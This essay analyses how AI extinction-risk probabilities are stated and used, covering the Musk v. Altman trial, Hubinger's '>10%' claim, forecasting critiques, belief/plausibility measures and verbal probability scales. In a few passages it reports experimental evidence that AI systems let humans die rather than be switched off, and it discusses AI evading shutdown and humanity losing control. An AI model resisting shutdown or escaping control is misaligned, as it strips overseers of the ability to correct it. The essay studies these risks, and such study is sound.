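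3. So, given how little we know about making these systems safe, it isn't sensible to make them more capable.

The argument is powerful because the gap between the estimates and Russell's limit is so large. If the 25% refers to the next ten years, it amounts to about 2.8% a year, or 2.8 million times the limit. An estimate a thousand times lower would still be about 2,500 times the limit. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or roughly 5,000 times the limit. Someone who accepts the first step therefore doesn't need to decide whether the experts or the superforecasters are right.

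That step, however, is a claim about what people would accept, and a computer scientist has no special authority on it. It also ignores AI's possible benefits. Under Palmer and Richardson's rule, the level of risk worth tolerating depends on what we would lose by avoiding it, and we could lose a great deal by giving up AI if it would cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. This is a good reason to doubt the exact limit, but the risk may still be unacceptable. Even if the limit were a hundred times higher, the superforecasters' median would exceed it by a factor of about fifty.

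More seriously, hardly anything could meet Russell's standard of confidence, because a safety argument may itself be wrong. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 if it is, the total risk is at least 1 in a million a year, a hundred times the limit. Applied strictly, his standard would forbid any technology if someone could describe a scenario in which it caused extinction.

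So the argument also needs some positive reason to think that AI in particular could kill everyone, like the coherent account of the harm that Germany's Constitutional Court demanded in the Large Hadron Collider case. Russell offered evidence that AI systems will let humans die rather than be switched off. If this comes from staged experiments, as PC Gamer suggests, it shows what a model does in an invented situation, not that a model could defeat every human attempt to stop it. It is a reason to ask developers for a better safety argument, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

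The second step can also mean two things. It can mean that nobody has shown the risk to be acceptably low, which requires no figures. Or it can mean that leading experts believe the risk is millions of times too high, which is much more alarming but depends on the estimates whose origin Russell couldn't explain. Only the first claim would have avoided the hearsay objection at trial.

### What the jurors heard

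The trial began on 27 April. Three days later, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Russell should be allowed to describe the most extreme risks. "We all could die because of AI," he told the judge, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that Russell could not discuss "extinction" or "catastrophe". She accepted that AI has risks, but said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She also found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field, and suspected that plenty of people wouldn't want to put humanity's future in his hands.

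Her reasoning in March was about unsupported probabilities, but she now excluded any discussion of extinction, with or without numbers, because it would distract from the claims about the charity.

By then the jurors had heard about extinction from Musk. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he said the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people trying to make money on it. A witness may explain his own motives, and Musk's fear helps explain why he funded a non-profit, whether or not the fear is well founded. But as a result, the jurors heard the most extreme claim about AI from the plaintiff and couldn't hear what the computer scientist he had hired thought of it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk agreed under cross-examination that running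 an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that xAI has that risk too.

Russell testified on 4 May. AP reports that he warned of racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and emotional attachments to chatbots that lead some users into psychosis. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and he described this "winner take all" struggle as a threat to humanity. That was about as close as he came to the forbidden subject. Punto Informatico's *L'unico esperto AI di Musk al processo avverte sui pericoli dell'AGI* adds cybersecurity and the difficulty of controlling AI systems. OpenAI's lawyers objected to parts of his testimony as speculative or beyond the scope of the case, and AI Law Wiki reports that the judge sustained several of the objections.

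On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers established that Russell had not assessed the company's structure or its safety policies. This probably hurt Musk more than the missing extinction probability did. Even if the jurors had believed AI was likely to kill everyone, they would have needed evidence that OpenAI had broken a promise.

The nine jurors didn't decide whether it had. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as calling her a "terrible activist Oakland judge". How dangerous AI is doesn't directly affect whether he missed a deadline, so the excluded testimony probably wouldn't have changed the result.

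### Whether Russell could have given his own probability

Judging by Wazzan's testimony, Russell would have had to define the event and the period, adopt a range as his own, and explain which facts led him to it and how. He could have started from a survey with published wording instead of quoting executives. For example, he could have taken the median of 5% from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and explained why his own estimate was higher or lower. This would have largely met the hearsay objection, because OpenAI could have cross-examined him on every step.

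Reliability would have been harder to establish. Wazzan could cite financial literature and the practice of valuing start-ups, but no one has a record of correctly forecasting extinctions. OpenAI would also have read out Russell's deposition. When pressed a second time for a reliable percentage, he had said this was "very difficult", partly because we don't understand how the systems work. A judge might still have admitted a wide, well-explained range under Rule 702, but after what Gonzalez Rogers said on 30 April, she seems very unlikely to have let the jury hear it.

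Musk's case didn't really need an extinction probability. The dispute was about what OpenAI's founders had promised, so what they believed in 2015 matters more than whether they were right. The Decoder quotes Altman as saying that year that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Since Altman was a defendant, the hearsay rule wouldn't have kept this out. The judge could still have excluded it as prejudicial, but it would have been much better evidence of OpenAI's purpose than a probability from Russell.

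Gonzalez Rogers had good reasons to exclude the extinction probabilities. Russell wouldn't vouch for them, they could have frightened the jurors, and OpenAI would have wanted to answer them with its own experts. Elsewhere in the March order, she refused to allow a "mini-trial" on any of four other side issues, including xAI's business and OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general, and a debate about extinction risk would have taken longer than any of those.

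Banning the subject altogether is harder to defend. Jurors who heard Russell list discrimination, job losses and misinformation could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that these were his worst fears. The scale of the danger was also part of Musk's explanation for wanting a charity. The risk of prejudice was smaller by 30 April than in March, because the fraud claims were gone and the judge herself would make the final decision.

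She could have let Russell say that he and many other researchers think AI could cause human extinction, that he had no reliable probability to offer, and that the jury didn't have to decide whether he was right. This would have taken a minute, and the jurors would have heard little that Musk hadn't already told them.

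## Whether to publish a single probability, and the alternatives

The judge in *Musk v. Altman* kept other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction from the nine jurors. Less than six months later, one such estimate reached millions of people. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post drew over 110 million views. The probability in the headlines came from Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic as head of its Alignment Science team. He agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

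### What "more than 10%" leaves out

Some reports changed the statement. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) dropped the words "more than", and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards". Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a former employee. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful, explaining that he was giving his own view and not Anthropic's, and that he thought the risk from today's models was low.

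Even the exact quotation leaves out most of what a reader needs. A 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a 10% chance that some system will be able to, or a 10% chance that one will do it. Hubinger presumably meant the second, but he didn't say whether he was assuming that companies carry on as they are or allowing for the chance that warnings like his make them slow down.

There is no range either, since "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%. He wrote that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is a reason to worry but doesn't explain why the figure is 10% and not 2% or 50%. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) quotes a BBC report that he did not spell out how the deaths would happen. Readers also can't tell from the number how his earlier forecasts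 turned out.

People also disagree about what a figure such as 10% means. Axios suggests that inside AI labs it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as if an aircraft maker were giving the odds of a crash. The two readings call for different responses, because you would ground a plane with a known 10% failure rate, but you might first inspect one that nobody understands.

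The figures that newspapers print next to Hubinger's are often probabilities of different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. It quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, as telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

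A fuller statement can still be short. One with invented numbers might read: "I put the chance that AI will have killed everyone by September 2036 at 15%, if companies keep their present pace and safeguards. More evidence could easily move me to 3% or 40%. I would halve my estimate if someone showed that we can reliably detect a model that is hiding its goals." Readers would then know what the guess was about and what would change it, though the guess would be no more accurate.

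### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policymakers shouldn't rely on such numbers, however fully people explain them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

The first is to count similar events in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, meaning a group of comparable drivers. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, the reference classes people have proposed include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent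 AI or lose control of it. Deaths caused by existing AI don't help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend in those deaths would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but from existing AI rather than superintelligent AI.

The second method is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, although no large one has struck in recorded history. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.

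That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, though they could be a reason to trust one forecaster over another, cannot show who is right about very small risks. Suppose forecaster F always states the true probability, and G does the same but never goes below 1%. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, they would need to answer roughly a trillion questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

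A trillion questions are needed only if the two forecasters answer different ones, because luck then swamps the tiny difference in their skill. If they answer the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, about 800 are enough. Around four of the 800 events would happen, while G's forecasts imply eight. So we can catch someone who exaggerates rare risks, as long as we learn the outcomes of hundreds of questions about rare events. But we can't tell whether someone who forecasts rare floods and bankruptcies well would also forecast extinction well. This part of the argument therefore adds little to the first, since the obstacle in both is that nothing else is similar enough to extinction.

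Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that "a forecaster said 10%" doesn't explain anything. They also doubt that officials interpret the figures consistently. For example, Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she put the risk at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

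Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of benchmark results and of AI's economic effects, where forecasters can build a relevant record. When they republished the essay more than two years later, they added a preface saying that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and considers it extremely valuable. They deny accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Their advice is for the people who receive the numbers, who may assume that a validated method produced them.

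### Estimates hidden inside decisions

Policy decisions still depend on how likely a risk is, even if nobody states a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments not to restrict AI development, because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. They prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and what range of estimates they have in mind. (Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute.) A reader who commented on the original essay similarly argued that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that a good policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

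Suppose a restriction would cost $100 billion and would halve the chance of a $100 trillion loss. On Palmer and Richardson's rule, it is worth having if the chance is above

$100 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 0.2%

A government that rejects the restriction as too expensive has implicitly judged the risk to be below 0.2%.

The hidden judgement, though, is only whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, and people may agree on that even if they can't agree on a precise estimate. Both of the tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, are above 0.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that both groups' estimates may be far too high, since people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. That is possible, but using it to argue that the risk is below 0.2% is also making an estimate.

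They could also reject the restriction without estimating anything, by arguing that a government has no right to impose burdens for reasons that citizens can reasonably reject. This is a better defence of their position. But it starts from the developer's freedom, and people exposed to a technology that might kill them could equally demand that its makers justify the risk to them. Better forecasts wouldn't settle which side has to provide the justification, because that is a moral question.

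Hickman also argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible", and makes the point with an example. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Both say they would be more worried if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack 1% likely and says it would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. But these figures don't fit together, because

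0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

so the chance of an attack followed by catastrophe is already ten times her total for catastrophe. The mistake ends up supporting Hickman's case. If the first person had said only that the risk was negligible and that an attack would worry her, nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

Hickman's evidence that forecasts can track a developing danger is less relevant, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. The evidence is a Metaculus forecast that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. Some commentators were still predicting no invasion at that point.

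These replies don't undermine their claim that nobody can justify a particular figure for extinction, or their demand that forecasters explain their reasoning. Their conclusion that the estimates are useless for policy is too strong, because some decisions would be the same for any probability within a very wide range. Their advice against restrictions doesn't follow from the unreliability of the estimates, and they would need separate evidence about what restrictions do to support it.

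Another comment on the essay identifies a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. The chance that an asteroid will wipe us out is lower if we count our ability to deflect it, but that doesn't mean we can skip building the means to do so. A probability of extinction from AI likewise depends on both the danger and what people might do about it. A government choosing a policy therefore needs one estimate of the risk with the policy and one without it.

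### Belief and plausibility

The simplest alternative to a single number is a range. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the full range of possible values because an average misleads when the values span several orders of magnitude. For a one-off event, a range is most useful when it shows how far the expert thinks her estimate would move if she knew more.

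Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes measures other than probability in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which side of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is written on the sides. He thinks that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, and that a single probability hides this.

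His method divides an expert's confidence into three parts that add up to 1:

- C, the strength of the evidence that the catastrophe will happen
- N, the strength of the evidence that it won't
- I, ignorance, which is whatever remains

C is called "belief", and 1 − N, which covers everything the evidence doesn't count against, is called "plausibility". The terms come from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics that the statistician Glenn Shafer set out in 1976.

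Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6, or 17%, because you know of only one side with a star. Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%, because only two sides are known to be blank. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

Suppose you have seen all six sides of a second die, and two have stars. The probability of rolling a star is again 1/3, but Belief and Plausibility are both 33%. If a star would cost you $60 and you could pay $15 to avoid rolling, the expected loss from rolling either die would be $20, so paying is better in both cases.

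The difference appears when someone offers to show you the hidden sides of the first die. If all three are blank, the expected loss from rolling falls to $10, so you would keep your $15 and roll. If each hidden side has a 1/3 chance of being a star, all three will be blank about 30% of the time, so a look is worth about $1.50. The second die has no hidden sides. A decision-maker can therefore use the gap between Belief and Plausibility, but not the probability, to judge whether it might be worth investigating before she commits herself.

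Lohn applies this to the 25% that the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration gave at the start. That figure could stand for either of these:

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Almost wholly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

In both rows the evidence against catastrophe is three times as strong as the evidence for it, so Lohn's formula, C/(C + N), gives 25%. If an official learned that her advisers were in the second row, she would have a strong reason to pay for research and to avoid anything irreversible. To find out which row advisers are in, Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

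The answers could also show what a dispute is about. Lohn points out that the sceptics' 0.1% and the concerned group's 25% are both compatible with a Belief of 0.05%. In that case, the groups would differ only over how strong the case against catastrophe is. Nobody asked the participants the extra questions, but Lohn doesn't think this is what happened, because the reasons they gave suggest that the concerned group also saw more evidence for catastrophe.

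### What the new measures cost

The method also produces new ambiguities. Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance (I). If you instead split the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the second row gives a probability of about 50%, twice what Lohn's formula gives from the same evidence.

Combining experts' judgements is harder still. Lohn takes two experts, one 15% confident that a catastrophe will happen and the other 20%, and calculates their joint assessment under different assumptions about what they meant. Two of the standard rules for combining judgements, Arthur Dempster's and Ronald Yager's, treat conflict between experts differently. Dempster's rule discards the weight on conflicting conclusions and scales up the rest, while Yager's counts that weight as ignorance.

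| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Rule | Joint Belief | Joint Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |

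The first Belief is the chance that the two experts' doubts don't both hold, 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32. It is more than ten times the lowest Belief, although the experts stated the same percentages throughout. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, Lohn recommends a third method, which gives a result between their individual assessments.

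He acknowledges that no rule is always best, that some give paradoxical results, and that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability, so their answers may be less accurate. He defends the measures mainly as a way of thinking and talking about risk. Even used that way, they could still mislead people. A newspaper could report the ignorant adviser's 99.7% as "experts say AI catastrophe almost certainly plausible", and many readers would remember only "almost certainly".

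### Deciding when the range is wide

Lohn doesn't say what to do when Belief is low and Plausibility is high. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, and the experts' Belief and Plausibility for that loss are 3% and 32%. If these are lower and upper limits on the probability (Lohn warns that they aren't always), the expected loss without the safeguard is between $3 million and $32 million. That range includes the $10 million cost, so the two figures don't settle whether the safeguard is worth buying.

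Decision theorists have several rules for such cases. The most cautious is to assume the worst figure in the range. If that figure is 32%, the safeguard is clearly worth buying. But with a Plausibility of 99.7%, this rule would justify almost any precaution, and the case against a technology would look stronger the less anyone knew about it.

A second rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. If you buy the safeguard and the risk was really 3%, you are $7 million worse off than if you hadn't, and if you don't buy it and the risk was 32%, you are $22 million worse off than if you had. Under this rule you would therefore buy. For a choice between two options like this one, the rule always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, here 17.5%.

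A third is to choose how much weight to give the pessimistic end. The safeguard is worth buying if that weight is above

(10 − 3) / (32 − 3) = 24%

Under each of these rules, a yes-or-no decision depends on a single number within the range, whether that is the top, the midpoint or a weighted average. Someone still has to choose that number, but when the expert gives a wide range, the choice falls to the decision-maker, which is where Jeffrey thought value judgements belonged.

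A wide range is more useful when the official has other options, such as buying a $1 million study first or a cheaper safeguard that she can cancel later. This is the sensible part of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to look for policies that suit many estimates. Such policies have limits, since a company has to either release a model or hold it back, and a study may finish too late if the danger is real.

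### Words with fixed meanings

Large organisations that report on uncertain subjects often use words with defined meanings instead of numbers. The best-known systems are those of the US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for the world's governments.

| Term | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
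| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The climate panel rates confidence on a separate scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. If the evidence is too thin for a probability, the panel can report the confidence alone. US intelligence analysts also state their confidence separately, as low, moderate or high, and their rules forbid putting it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Otherwise, a reader could easily mistake "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" for a statement about how unlikely the attack is.

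Two scales let an expert say that something is unlikely and that she has little evidence for that judgement. This conveys much of what Lohn wants from his three numbers, with less mathematics.

But the systems are inconsistent with each other. An event with a 60% probability is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The systems are also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. On the climate scale, Hubinger could truthfully have called extinction within a decade "unlikely" if his estimate was anywhere from 10% to 33%, and the statement would have drawn little attention. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers both one in 200 and one in a billion, so a scale for extreme risks would need several more steps below 1%.

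Readers also don't give the words their official meanings. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer later asked 23 NATO officers to put numbers on such phrases, and their answers, which Hickman reproduces, also varied widely.

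In a British experiment that Peter Knapp and colleagues published in 2004, 120 heart patients read about a drug's side effects, described either in words or in figures. European guidelines define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their chance of getting it at 34% on average, while those who read the actual figure, 2.5%, put it at 8%. For inflammation of the pancreas, the average estimate was 18% among those who read that it was "rare" and 2% among those who read the figure, 0.04%. Patients who read the figures still overestimated their risk, but by much less.

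A table of definitions at the front of a report is not enough to make readers interpret its probability terms as intended. In a study published in 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from one of the climate panel's reports. The volunteers' interpretations departed from the official definitions even when they could look the definitions up. A later study in 24 countries found that people tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and that printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought their answers closer to the definitions.

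### The two international reports on AI

Two international bodies now assess AI somewhat as the climate panel assesses climate change. The first, a group of more than 100 independent experts, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The second is a panel of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and expects the first comprehensive one in 2027.

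The two reports treat disagreement a little differently. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledges that its contributors differ on some points. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence describes the panel's mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements, without taking sides on policy.

Both reports discuss the strength of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uneven, describing it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity weaknesses, but identifying gaps where uncertainty remains high. According to Fudan University, the UN report also has a section on evidence gaps. These are statements about confidence, in the climate panel's sense, so they don't indicate how large or probable a harm is.

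The findings that reached the press are harder to use. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) leads with the UN panel's conclusion that no one can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. This has the same weakness as a developer's "cannot rule out", because it is true whether the risk is one in a million or one in two. Axios reports a more definite finding from the *International AI Safety Report*, that today's systems aren't capable of making humanity lose control. This is more informative because evidence could prove it wrong. But it concerns the present, so Hubinger, who also thinks the current risk is low, could accept it without changing his 10% estimate.

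The UN panel could do more with its comprehensive report, because it has 40 members and a mandate to record where they differ. It could ask them all a precise question, such as how likely it is that an AI system will, before 2030, evade an attempt to shut it down outside a test. It could then publish how many chose each probability range and how strong they thought the evidence was. If 12 members said below 1%, 10 said between 1% and 10%, and 18 said above 10%, a government would learn much more than it would from a statement that experts disagree.
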